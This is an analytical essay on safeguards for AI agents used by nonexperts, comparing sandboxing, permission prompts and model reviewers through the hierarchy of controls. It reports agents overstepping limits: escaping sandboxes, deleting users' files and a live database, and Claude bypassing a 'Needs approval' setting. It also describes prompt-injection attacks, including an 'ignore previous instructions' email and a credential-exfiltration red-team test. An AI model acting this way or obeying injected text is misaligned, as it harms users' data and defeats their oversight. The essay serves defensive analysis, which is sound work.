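# Engineered containment or user vigilance: how to deploy AI agents to nonexperts

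## What an agent can do to its user, and the ways to limit it

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Early agents were largely for programmers, but companies now also sell them for ordinary office work. Their users therefore include nonexperts, meaning people who cannot reliably predict an action's effects from the agent's technical description. For example, someone can ask in plain English for a tidy desktop and then be asked to approve a line of code. The main question in deploying agents to nonexperts is what should stop a bad action before it does damage. The candidates are the user, a second model, and a fixed limit on what the agent can reach.

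### How an agent acts

The language model inside an agent only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into action. The software around the model sends it the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out the call, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the closing message may be a poor guide to what happened, since the main product is often a change to files on the machine.

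Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states that "the model never runs anything." The model proposes actions, and the surrounding software executes them. Ordinary code can therefore always block a proposed action, alter it or hold it for someone's decision before it runs.

Designers must decide what an agent can touch and when it must ask, as UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* put it. The agent asks through a permission prompt, a request that the user allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. Limits on what the agent can touch are called containment, and software outside the model enforces them whatever the agent or the user intends.

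Forms of containment include sandboxes, virtual machines and egress controls. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can use only listed files and network addresses. *Sandbox*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term a little more broadly, as restricting an untrusted application to an essential set of permissions. A virtual machine isolates programs further by running them in a simulated computer with its own operating system, separate from the user's, where they cannot access the user's files unless someone connects a folder. An egress control limits where data may go from the agent's environment, so an agent with access to a confidential file still cannot upload it to an unlisted address.

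Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Containment shrinks the blast radius, while a permission prompt leaves it unchanged and at best makes the damage less likely.

A boundary also restricts only the actions that pass through it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the tool that runs commands but not to tools supplied by other providers. Connectors, which give an agent access to outside services such as email or a calendar, can also fall outside the boundary, so an agent that cannot access files outside one folder may still be able to send email.

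### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* groups the dangers by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outsider.

Users can cause harm deliberately or through carelessness. Anthropic's examples of carelessness include telling the agent to bypass an annoying check and running a destructive command without understanding it.

The model can also make mistakes when nobody has asked for anything risky. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and the agent deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, alleged that in February 2026 he asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop and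 lost a folder with 15 years of family photos (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1441*). In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent said its script had run a delete command on what it took for a separate, empty folder. Both cases are individual users' accounts retold in the press, so they show what kind of loss can happen but not how often it does.

Better models alone will not solve this problem. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Some have left a sandbox to finish a task. Overreach, meaning any action beyond what the user's task called for, can result from a model's competence as easily as from its confusion.

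Outsiders mostly reach the agent through what it reads. In prompt injection, they plant instructions in content such as a web page, an email or a document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic gives Cowork users the example of a request to summarise a mailbox in which one message contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and transfer $1,000. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this works because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

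According to Anthropic, this kind of attack requires an agent that can both read material from outside the user's trusted boundary and take actions that could harm the user. Many routine office tasks meet both conditions. For example, an agent that tidies a downloads folder may open documents that strangers wrote.

In practice the sources of harm overlap. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Davidov had given Cowork permission to delete "temporary office files". The loss of the photos was a model error, but Davidov had also handed a deletion job to a program whose commands he was not checking line by line. Blaming either the model or the user does little to show which safeguard would have saved the photos.

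### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety has a long record with the same choice, between changing the hazard and changing how people behave around it. The result is the hierarchy of controls, a ranking of safety measures that puts those that depend least on human behaviour first. The version in general use in the United States comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the public health agency to which NIOSH belongs, gives five levels in order of preference:

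1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for example by redesigning a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the source of the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink in place of solvent-based ink.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard from reaching the worker, with barriers or ventilation.
4. Administrative controls change working practice through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on who may enter an area.
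5. Personal protective equipment is what the worker wears: gloves, hard hats, respirators.

The levels are ordered by how much human action they need. The top three control exposure, in the CDC's words, "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. A guard over a saw blade protects even tired or new workers, including those who never read the warning sign beside it or have forgotten what it said.

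The preference for engineering controls over protective equipment is older than the five-level list. Texas Department of Insurance's *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls* credits the US National Safety Council with introducing the hierarchy in 1950, and says the present five steps became prominent through a 2007 NIOSH programme. *Personal Protective Equipment*, by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of the US Congress, traces the preference to at least 1938, when the commentary to a standard advised granite cutters' employers to remove dust with an exhaust system before resorting to respirators. A 1947 textbook called respirators a last line of defence. In 1971 the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote the preference into federal rules.

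There was evidence for it, at least for the bottom of the list. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate that hearing protectors cut noise at work only about a third as much as they did in the laboratory. When OSHA inspections found workers overexposed to a hazard, the inspectors cited faults in the employer's respirator programme 40 to 70 percent of the time. Ventilation, by contrast, works continuously without supervision and doesn't have to fit anyone's face. But a fan can stop, so respirators still have to be on hand.

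The main objection to engineering controls was cost. For one lead standard, OSHA estimated that industry would pay nearly $130 million a year for engineering controls and about $78 million if it could use respirators instead. At hearings, nearly every safety professional endorsed the general preference for engineering controls, but many of those who spoke for employers said it did not suit their own workplace. Software companies face a similar temptation because a dialog box is cheaper to build than an isolated environment.

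An agent on a home computer is a consumer product. Product safety has a shorter version of the ranking, which *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) summarises as design, guard and warn. The maker first tries to design the hazard out, then puts a guard between it and the user, and only then relies on a warning. The case for design and guards is, if anything, stronger for consumer products than for workplaces, because an employer can train and check on workers, while a company that sells to strangers can do little of either.

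### One deletion command at five levels

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent proposes this:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

Anthropic uses this line as an example of what a non-technical worker should not have to judge. It finds every file in the current folder and all folders inside it whose name ends in ".tmp", and deletes each one without sending it to the bin. The single dot stands for whatever folder the agent is in, so the same line can be harmless or ruinous depending on where it runs. Without the four characters ".tmp", it would delete every file it found, but the two versions look much the same to the office worker.

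Elimination means that the agent has no way to delete files. It can sort them into subfolders, including one for files that look like rubbish, which the worker then deletes by hand or keeps. According to UT Austin's slides, a rule against commands beginning with `rm -rf`, a forceful form of the delete command, does not stop the agent from running a script that deletes files. An agent that can run arbitrary commands can delete files no matter which phrases are forbidden. It can also destroy a file by saving another one over it. Elimination therefore requires replacing the general command line with a few narrow tools, which makes the agent less useful for everything else.

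Under substitution, the software moves every file the agent deletes to a recoverable bin. That alone would have helped Davidov a good deal. NDTV reports that the agent deleted more than 15,000 of his photos through the terminal, which bypassed the Trash. The CDC warns that a substitute can bring its own risks. A recoverable bin fills the disk and keeps confidential documents that the worker believes are gone.

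An engineering control has the software copy the folder and confine the agent to the copy in a sandbox, where it cannot reach the original. The worker still has to decide whether to keep the result, but an office worker can do that by opening the tidied folder and looking for the contracts. With several thousand files, this check will be cursory, so it makes sense to keep the original for a while.

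However, confinement has to keep the agent out of files it isn't permitted to change. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to Cross, the user had explicitly told it to change only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a junction, a Windows folder link to a different location, through which the agent reached the real files. Telling an agent to stay inside a copy does not block its access to other files. Even a software check can fail in the same way unless it follows each link to its destination before determining whether a file is inside the permitted folder.

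The CDC adds that the best engineering controls are part of the original design and need minimal action from the user. By that standard, a sandbox that the user must switch on is a weak control. UT Austin's slides describe Claude Code's sandbox as off by default, while a new installation of Codex starts with its sandbox on.

One administrative control is the permission prompt. The agent shows the worker the line above and waits for a yes or a no. He cannot tell which is right, and a no stops the job he asked for. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate, makes this worse. Other administrative controls are fairer to him. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, the American college's guide for its Cowork users, says to keep financial records, passwords and personal data out of any folder the agent can access. An office worker knows which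 files those are, but he has to remember the advice every time he connects a folder.

A backup is like protective equipment in that it limits the harm from an accident but doesn't prevent it. Both of the users who lost documents and photos recovered them from backups. Baude's files survived in the version history of Dropbox, an online storage service, and Apple's support staff helped Davidov restore the photos through iCloud. Cross stresses that Claude had no access to Dropbox's history. If the agent can write to the backup drive, the backup may be lost along with the original. Backups also can't undo sending an email or leaking a file.

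### Where the analogy fits badly

The ranking applies to agents only by analogy, and nobody has shown that it predicts how well their safeguards work. A healthcare study gives reason for caution. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, sorted 42 safety measures from four British hospital teams into the NIOSH levels. They classed 35 as administrative, a level that ranks as weak. They had more doubts about the ranking than about the hospitals, because it ignores how well a measure fits the particular hazard and how well people carry it out.

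Their sorting also shows that the levels are hard to tell apart. One of their engineering controls is prescribing software that holds back a prescription until a pharmacist has checked it. A permission prompt holds back a command in the same way, but the pharmacist is qualified to check what is held back. When the user is a nonexpert, the prompt's protection depends almost entirely on a judgement he isn't equipped to make, which is a good reason to leave it among the administrative controls.

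Backups are also hard to place in the hierarchy, because they repair harm rather than prevent it as gloves do. Jensen, in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, treats recovery after harm as a separate strategy, alongside protective equipment and warnings, and declines to rank the three. An automatic backup also requires less of the user than a prompt does, so by the hierarchy's logic it arguably should not rank last.

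The model reviewer, a second model that decides whether an agent's action may proceed, fits the hierarchy worst, because no level covers a safeguard that runs automatically but can be persuaded. It resembles an engineering control in that it needs nothing from the user, but it relies on judgement, which can err. By Anthropic's figures, its own reviewer misses about 17 percent of overreaching actions. Unlike a ventilation fan, a reviewer can mistake a harmful action for a safe one, and an agent can reword a request until the reviewer approves it.

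The ranking does show that people click on things they do not understand. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but should expect from ordinary human behaviour. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it for AI systems in much the same terms, adding interaction with other systems as a possible cause. One example is a nonexpert who wants his folder tidied and approves a deletion command he cannot read.

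There are three positions on how to keep a nonexpert user safe. Some people put containment first, arguing that designers should limit what the agent can reach and should not count on the user to catch its mistakes. Others would have the user approve consequential actions, because the files belong to the user, who knows best what should be done with them. A third group would leave the decision to a second model, which can read the command and does not get tired. A product can use all three, so the disagreement is over which one a nonexpert's safety should depend on when the others fail.

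## The case for containment first

The office worker doesn't know enough to judge the deletion command, so being careful will not help him, and a design that relies on him to answer correctly gives him very little protection. Containment should set a limit that still holds when prompts and better models have failed, whatever the user clicked and whatever the model was trying to do.

Anthropic made this case in May 2026, in its account of how it contains three products. It advises designers to restrict the agent's environment before trying to steer the model's behaviour. Training, instructions and automated review only change what an agent tends to do, so each will miss something if the agent takes enough actions. A boundary works the same way whatever the cause. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing can extract it from there, whether the attempt starts with a careless user, an attacker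 or a model pursuing its goal in an unexpected way.

In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, as if asking a colleague for a small favour. The prompt's setup steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model-level defences are designed to detect departures from the user's wishes, so they did not apply when the user supplied the instructions. A block on the outgoing transfer would have stopped the theft regardless. The researcher wrote the prompt to succeed, so the result doesn't show how often real attacks work. But the user and the model failed together, so neither could have served as a check on the other.

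### What each product can reach

The chat service claude.ai can write code and run it in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container is a closed space for running programs, with an extra layer of software between them and the server's operating system. The agent can reach the session's files and any connectors the user has added. It cannot reach the user's disk, because none of its code runs on the user's computer. The container's files disappear when the session ends.

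That leaves the user little to judge beyond which connectors to add and whether to let the container go online. By default, Anthropic turns network access off for new Enterprise customers and limits Team customers to package managers, the services from which programs download additional code. This much containment makes the agent less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot work on files where the user keeps them.

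Claude Code runs on the programmer's own machine, with access to files, the command line and the network. At launch it could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or went online. Anthropic thought this would work because most of its users were developers, who can read shell commands and know what a forceful delete does. Users still developed approval fatigue within weeks. The company then added an operating-system sandbox that lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and blocks network access by default. A command can still read a private key elsewhere on the disk, but it has no obvious way to send the key anywhere.

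Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. The built-in file tools still run directly on the machine, as do hooks (scripts that start automatically at set moments) and local tool servers (separate programs that give the agent extra tools). Anthropic does not consider the sandbox sufficient for unattended runs, and recommends putting all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine for those. When a command needs to access something outside the sandbox, the programmer has to judge a request written in command-line terms.

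Claude Cowork is designed for nonexperts. Anthropic concluded that when typical users lack the expertise to decide whether to approve an exception, the containment boundary should be absolute and always on.

### Cowork, piece by piece

The first version of Cowork put the entire agent inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user picks a folder, and the software mounts it, which makes it accessible inside the virtual machine. The agent can see nothing else on the computer except a configuration folder. Each mount is read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The no-delete mode suits tidying a folder, since the agent can sort files but can't remove them, although it might still ruin one by overwriting it. Companies can restrict which folders their staff may mount.

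Passwords and other credentials stay in the keychain, the password store of the user's operating system, and never enter the virtual machine. The virtual machine gets a token that has reduced rights and works for only one session. A stolen token gives a thief much less access than the user's login would, and Anthropic's design allows for revoking the token without invalidating the login.

Outgoing traffic passes through a filter that allows only listed addresses. Anthropic used to think of this list as a set of safe destinations. After a researcher showed that files could leak through a permitted address, it began to treat each entry as permission to do anything the agent can do there.

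The most distinctive feature of Anthropic's first Cowork design was that no component had the authority to exempt a command from confinement. In Claude Code, a process with full rights sits outside the sandbox and decides whether to apply it to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command unconfined. Neither could do so in the first Cowork, where the agent worked as an ordinary user of a small Linux computer and nothing could grant it an exception.

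Anthropic later moved two parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. The first was the agent loop, which queries the model and carries out its tool calls. While the loop ran inside the virtual machine, any failure at startup made Cowork unusable. With the loop outside, Claude could still respond and help find the fault. The second was the local tool servers, which were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it updated. Those that worked with a local database had to run on the computer itself anyway.

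### What the move cost

Anthropic says moving the agent loop had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still enforces file and network controls on the code the agent executes. This is right for code, since the office worker's deletion command would still run inside the virtual machine and could delete only what he had mounted.

But an agent does more than execute code. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, a support page from June 2026, lists what now runs directly on the user's computer: conversation handling, file reads and writes in connected folders, web fetches and local tool servers. An "application-layer permission system" governs them, which means the Cowork software itself checks each request against the rules. The file and web tools keep working even if the virtual machine fails to start, which shows that the virtual machine is not what confines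 them.

If a file tool's check fails inside the virtual machine, the tool still can't open the rest of the disk, because the rest of the disk isn't there. When the tool runs directly on the computer, the check has to keep it away from those files. Anthropic's page describes no further barrier if the check mishandles a folder link, the kind of fault behind the 48,000 deleted files.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, independently supports this concern. The team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers application-level controls insufficient for coding agents, mainly because an application can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see or control the other programs that the command launches. This objection doesn't apply to Cowork's shell commands, because they still run in the virtual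 machine. It matters little for a simple tool that opens or saves a single file, but it applies fully to local tool servers, which are programs in their own right. The team recommends sandboxing every agent operation, including the startup scripts of tool servers.

Anthropic answers that a local tool server is like any other software a user might install, and that administrators can decide which ones to allow. An office may well have an administrator, but a home user does not, and Anthropic's device-level controls for this apply only to Team and Enterprise plans. *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users that local tool servers run with the same permissions as any other program and asks them to evaluate each extension carefully before installing it. Few nonexperts could do that, so the move handed back to home users a technical judgement that containment was supposed to make unnecessary.

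Web access is harder to assess because Anthropic's pages differ. The June page says the organisation's network settings cover web fetches. The safety guide, which mostly describes tasks that run in the cloud, says network permissions do not apply to web fetch, web search or tool servers, but that fetches can go only to search results and addresses the user has shared. Both pages may be accurate for the sessions they describe, but someone who sets a network limit could easily believe it covers more than it does.

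Anthropic's word "minimal" is therefore fair for code but too generous for tool servers. Anthropic gives a reason for the word but does not report trying the same attacks on both designs. The virtual machine was also already an imperfect barrier. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that researchers found in July that Cowork could escape it and read credentials on a Mac.

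The design has since changed again for individual customers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, their new tasks have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October 2026, with no option to keep them on the computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a temporary sandbox that again holds both the agent loop and the code. All traffic leaves through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass, and connector credentials never enter the sandbox. That restores a hard boundary around the loop. But when a task needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app still decides whether to hand it over by checking the user's permissions. If it does, a copy of the file goes to Anthropic's servers.

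### What is left for the user to judge

Anthropic's table comparing its three designs lists reliance on the user as "N/A" for Cowork, an overstatement that the company's own safety guide contradicts. Anthropic writes in the guide that isolation limits where the code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". The guide asks users to choose which folders and websites to open to the agent, to stop a task that goes beyond what they asked for, and to approve any permanent deletion. In *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic also warns that when the agent clicks and types in the user's own programs, there is no sandbox between it and those programs, and the main safeguard is a permission prompt for each one.

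Critics can also question whether containment is an alternative to user judgement. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that 16 let people set boundaries, such as permitted folders, and 15 ask for approval at runtime. They count both as forms of human participation, because a boundary expresses what someone wants. They also observe that boundaries tend to widen, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission and nothing later removes it.

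Containment is defensible even though it still relies on the user's judgment, which is a good objection to it. In its strongest form, it requires the user to make decisions about his own files but leaves the meaning of commands to the software. An office worker can decide whether an agent should see the folder with his tax returns because he knows what is in it, decides once, and can take his time. If he has to approve a deletion command instead, he must judge something he doesn't understand while waiting for a job to finish.

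### The arithmetic of supervision and containment

The argument becomes clearer as a formula for the expected loss over some period:

expected loss = N × p × m × D

Here N is the number of actions the agent takes, p is the chance that an action is harmful, m is the chance that the check misses a harmful action, and D is the average damage when one goes through. Better training lowers p. Supervision by a user or a second model lowers m. Containment lowers D by limiting the damage any one action can do.

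If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a year and one in a thousand is harmful, it takes ten harmful actions that year. These numbers are invented.

| Design | Share of harmful actions missed | Average damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive user, no containment | 50% | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Very good reviewer, no containment | 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Containment, no check at all | 100% | $50 | $500 |
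| Containment and inattentive user | 50% | $50 | $250 |

The result depends on the numbers, but the same comparison works for any values. Let c be the fraction of the average damage that remains after containment, which is 0.05 in the table. The loss is N × p × cD with containment and no check, and N × p × mD with a check and no containment, so containment alone does better whenever c is smaller than m. Anthropic's model reviewer misses 17 percent of overreaching actions. If it missed the same share of all harmful actions, containment alone would do better than the reviewer alone as long as it removed more than 83 percent of the average damage.

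Whether containment can do that depends on where the valuable files are. If the agent works on a copy, or in a folder of old downloads, c may be close to zero. If the user connects the folder that holds everything he cares about, c is close to one and the boundary achieves almost nothing. Davidov's case seems to be of the second kind. He had asked the agent to organise the desktop from which his photos vanished, so the agent could still have reached them if it had been confined to that desktop.

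The four terms also depend on each other, which multiplying averages ignores, and most of the dependence favours containment. If the agent becomes ten times busier, the user sees far more prompts and pays less attention to each. Suppose the miss rate of the very good reviewer in the table rises from 10 to 50 percent under that load. The loss then rises fiftyfold, from $1,000 to $50,000, while the loss under containment alone rises only tenfold, to $5,000.

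An attacker will prefer an action that is both damaging and hard to spot, so the harmful actions that get past the check may do more damage than the average one. The same can happen to a nonexpert without any attacker, as with the deletion command that looks much the same with and without ".tmp". The ceiling on damage still holds in both cases.

Containment can weaken oversight, because designers who trust a boundary tend to remove the checks inside it. Anthropic presents this as a benefit, since a tight perimeter allows for less oversight. But without those checks, m rises towards one inside the boundary. Removing them makes sense only if the boundary reduces damage by more than the checks were catching.

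The formula also helps explain why Anthropic now puts containment first. The company says better training and safeguards have steadily made failure less likely, while the potential damage keeps growing as people grant agents more access. By May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. When p falls and D rises, the total can move either way, so a ceiling on D makes it less important to predict the direction.

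### Fewer interruptions

Companies are more willing to adopt containment because it makes the product more pleasant to use, even though a sandbox costs more to build than a dialog box. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones.

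An agent can stop for reasons other than a prompt, so the two figures measure different things and do not show that one sandbox is twice as good as the other. The reasoning behind both sandboxes is the same, however. In its forum announcement *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor explains that it chose a sandbox over very detailed lists of approved commands. Commands in the sandbox run automatically but without network access, and users who dislike this can still choose to approve every action.

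Neither percentage measures safety, since a company could cut prompts by 100 percent by approving everything. The figures do show that most of what these agents do in a normal working day fits inside a fairly tight boundary. Claude Code's users were already approving about 93 percent of prompts, so they would probably have approved most of the ones that disappeared. The hope that people will read the remaining 16 in every 100 more carefully is plausible, but a drop in prompts is not evidence that they do.

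Wang and colleagues describe strict defaults, such as a container with no network access, as safe but obstructive. A user whose task needs the network has to get around the boundary, and the easiest way may be to turn it off.

### Replit replaces an instruction with a barrier

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a 12-day coding experiment. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, Lemkin had given the agent clear instructions, but it did not ask for confirmation first. Those instructions were a purely administrative control.

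The agent was able to delete the data because Replit, according to SaaStr, gave each app a single database for both testing and live customer data. Wang and colleagues likewise trace the loss to an overly broad configuration that let the agent write to live resources during development.

In a post of 20 July, which NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible". He announced an automatic separation of development databases (for the test version of an app) from production databases (for the version customers use) "to prevent this categorically", rather than promising firmer instructions.

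Replit has kept the barrier. Its documentation now states that the agent can change the development database but cannot modify the production database, and that it sees live data only through a read-only copy. A mistaken deletion is as likely as before, but it would now destroy some test records instead of a company's customer data.

A nonexpert can still approve the destruction of live data when he publishes a new version of the app. The agent's changes to the structure of the test database then carry over to the live one, and they can include deleting a whole table. Renaming a table also loses its data unless the user confirms the rename when asked. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a copy of the live database, and waits for approval. Deciding at this predictable moment, with a warning and a copy to experiment on, is much better than having to approve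 a raw command in the middle of a task.

This is one case, Replit acted under heavy public criticism, and the case doesn't show how many losses the separation has prevented. But Replit began rolling out the separation within days of the loss, which counts against the claim that a technical barrier is too difficult for a consumer product.

### Is the ranking more than an assumption?

The hierarchy of controls also supports containment first, though a critic may reply that its ranking is merely an old assumption. Liberati and colleagues come close to making this criticism of its use in hospitals. They object that its levels group measures with little in common. Training, for example, counts as a single weak measure, whether it is a lecture or a realistic simulation for a whole team. They also think the ranking neglects what makes a measure last, such as the backing of managers and influential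 doctors. They would rather classify safety measures without ranking them.

A designer who looks only at the levels would also miss differences between agent controls at the same level. For example, a prompt that shows a raw command and one that names the files the command will delete are both administrative controls, but an office worker can understand the file names.

The hospital study is weak evidence against the hierarchy because it only sorts planned measures by type and does not test whether any of them made patients safer. The case against the hierarchy rests on the paper's own reasoning and on other research, some of which found that good training and teamwork programmes work well. British healthcare has also not abandoned the hierarchy in response to the critique. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes a course for patient safety specialists in England, commissioned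 in 2023, that encouraged them to use the hierarchy to rank possible actions. The course was completed by 483 people, which is some evidence that the hierarchy is popular but not that it is correct.

Better evidence comes from studies of accidents at work. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies covering 120 safety measures, 16 of them randomised trials. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, and worked best when they protected people without anyone at the workplace having to choose to use them. Safety training was not effective on its own. The authors conclude that their results agree with the hierarchy.

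The review by Dyreborg and colleagues supports the ranking's main division, between changing the hazard and changing people's behaviour, but not the order of all five levels, because it counts elimination and substitution as engineering controls. They rate about a third of the studies as high quality, and they could not check whether journals had favoured studies with positive results. They also describe the evidence on training and administrative controls as limited or insufficient, which makes the comparison less secure than the headline result suggests.

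An engineering control on an agent probably needs more testing and repair than a guard on a saw, because a capable model, unlike a saw, may find a gap in the control while doing a task, and an attacker will search for one deliberately.

The finding about "decision-to-use" seems the safest to apply to software, because people forget to switch on software protections much as they forget to put on safety equipment. It favours Cowork, which isolates the agent's code for every user, over Claude Code, whose sandbox protects only those who turn it on. It also suggests that the weakest part of Cowork's design is leaving users to choose which folders to connect. A user in a hurry can connect his entire Documents folder, giving the agent access to nearly all his files even though the isolation works as Anthropic intended.

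## The case for leaving decisions with the user

Cowork lets the person who connects a folder decide where the containment boundary goes. People who favour user control would give users a similar say over much more of what an agent does. They argue that the right permission depends on who the user is and what the job is, and that a company writing one policy for all its customers knows neither. They add that users should be able to see what they have granted and take it back, which a nonexpert can want without understanding shell commands.

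### What a single policy misses

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The policy is too strict for a customer who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for one who never wants the passport shared. Better engineering can't settle this, because the two customers want different things. They therefore distinguish product-level permissions, which are the same for every customer, from user-level permissions, which each user can set.

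Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well a model could predict people's choices about sharing data. They asked 205 participants to imagine training a personal assistant and decide which data it could share in scenarios about health, money and entertainment. The answers varied with the context of the request, the kind of data and how much the participant cared about privacy. The model predicted 66.9 percent of the answers correctly without data on a participant's earlier decisions, and 85.1 percent with it.

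Going by the lower figure, a maker's policy might get about one decision in three wrong for a user it knows nothing about. But participants often made similar choices, so a sensible default can satisfy many people. The model was also predicting people's choices, which may not have been good for them. Wu and colleagues found that participants commonly granted too much or too little access, and a model that learns from such choices will also learn the mistakes.

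Wu and colleagues consider permissions indispensable, but they don't think the two kinds used on phones suit agents. Permissions given at installation work only if the app's needs are known in advance, and an agent works out what it needs as it goes. Permissions given at the moment of use are fine for a phone app that needs the camera, but an agent may need a dozen pieces of data for one booking. The researchers would have software learn each user's preferences and answer most permission requests on the user's behalf, so people can favour user control without favouring prompts.

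### From a choice to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users influence an agent's permissions. Eight were peer-reviewed papers, 12 were preprints, and one was an open-source program with no accompanying paper. They asked how the user specifies a policy, how the software turns the policy into an internal rule, and how it enforces that rule while the agent works.

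Six of the systems let people write their policy in ordinary language. Five offer a fixed menu, like the "always", "once" and "never" options for phone permissions. Another five have a model predict the policy from the request and its context, without asking the user. The rest use labels for private and public data, structured rules or program code, and few nonexperts could write the rules or the code.

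The user's input then has to become a rule the software can apply. In nine systems, the user's choice is already the rule. Four use a language model to translate the input into a rule, which is convenient but can introduce errors. If the office worker writes "stay out of my tax papers", the model has to work out which folders he means, and it may miss one.

Twelve of the 21 enforce the rule without letting a model decide, mostly through ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Three of the twelve also ask the user to make decisions while the agent runs. Most of the other nine depend on a model's judgement or on code that a model writes, and Michael and Roesner warn that prompt injection can influence both.

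Michael and Roesner checked whether the 21 designs require little effort from the user, state a formally precise policy, and enforce it without variation. None fully achieves all three, though they think it is technically possible. The designs do worse on revocation, which is a poor result for proposals whose purpose is user control. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission afterwards, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two adjust the policy according to what the user allows or denies, but the user can't prevent or undo the adjustment.

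### What five products let people control

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five products from two companies: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They started each product in a clean environment and, where possible, gave it access to something such as a Gmail account or the Desktop folder. They then gave it tasks under each available setting, revoked the access and tried again.

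The products tended either to ask the user about action after action or to rely on automated review that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give approval in advance. Codex offered automated review as an explicit setting, off by default, but the setting applied to every tool in the session.

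ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser, so users could not approve or forbid the agent's actions there. The agent opened Gmail, for example, without the permission it needed elsewhere.

The Claude chatbot did have settings, but one was misleading. With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude sometimes created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably expect Claude to ask first. The only way to stop the behaviour was to remove Claude's access to the tool.

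Cowork users could not revoke folder access in the app after granting it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session kept it and would use it again if the user reopened that session, contrary to what Cowork's dialog suggested. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only permanent remedies were the operating system's controls, where they existed, or uninstalling Cowork. The danger is limited because someone has to reopen the old session, but a person who shares a tax folder for an afternoon should be able to stop sharing it.

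Michael and Roesner studied closed products from the outside, which limits their account in places. They list the agent's best efforts among Cowork's means of enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the virtual machine Anthropic describes, at least for shell commands. They also ran their tests before October, when Anthropic moved individual customers' new tasks to its own servers. They examined what the controls offered but not whether using them helped anyone avoid a loss.

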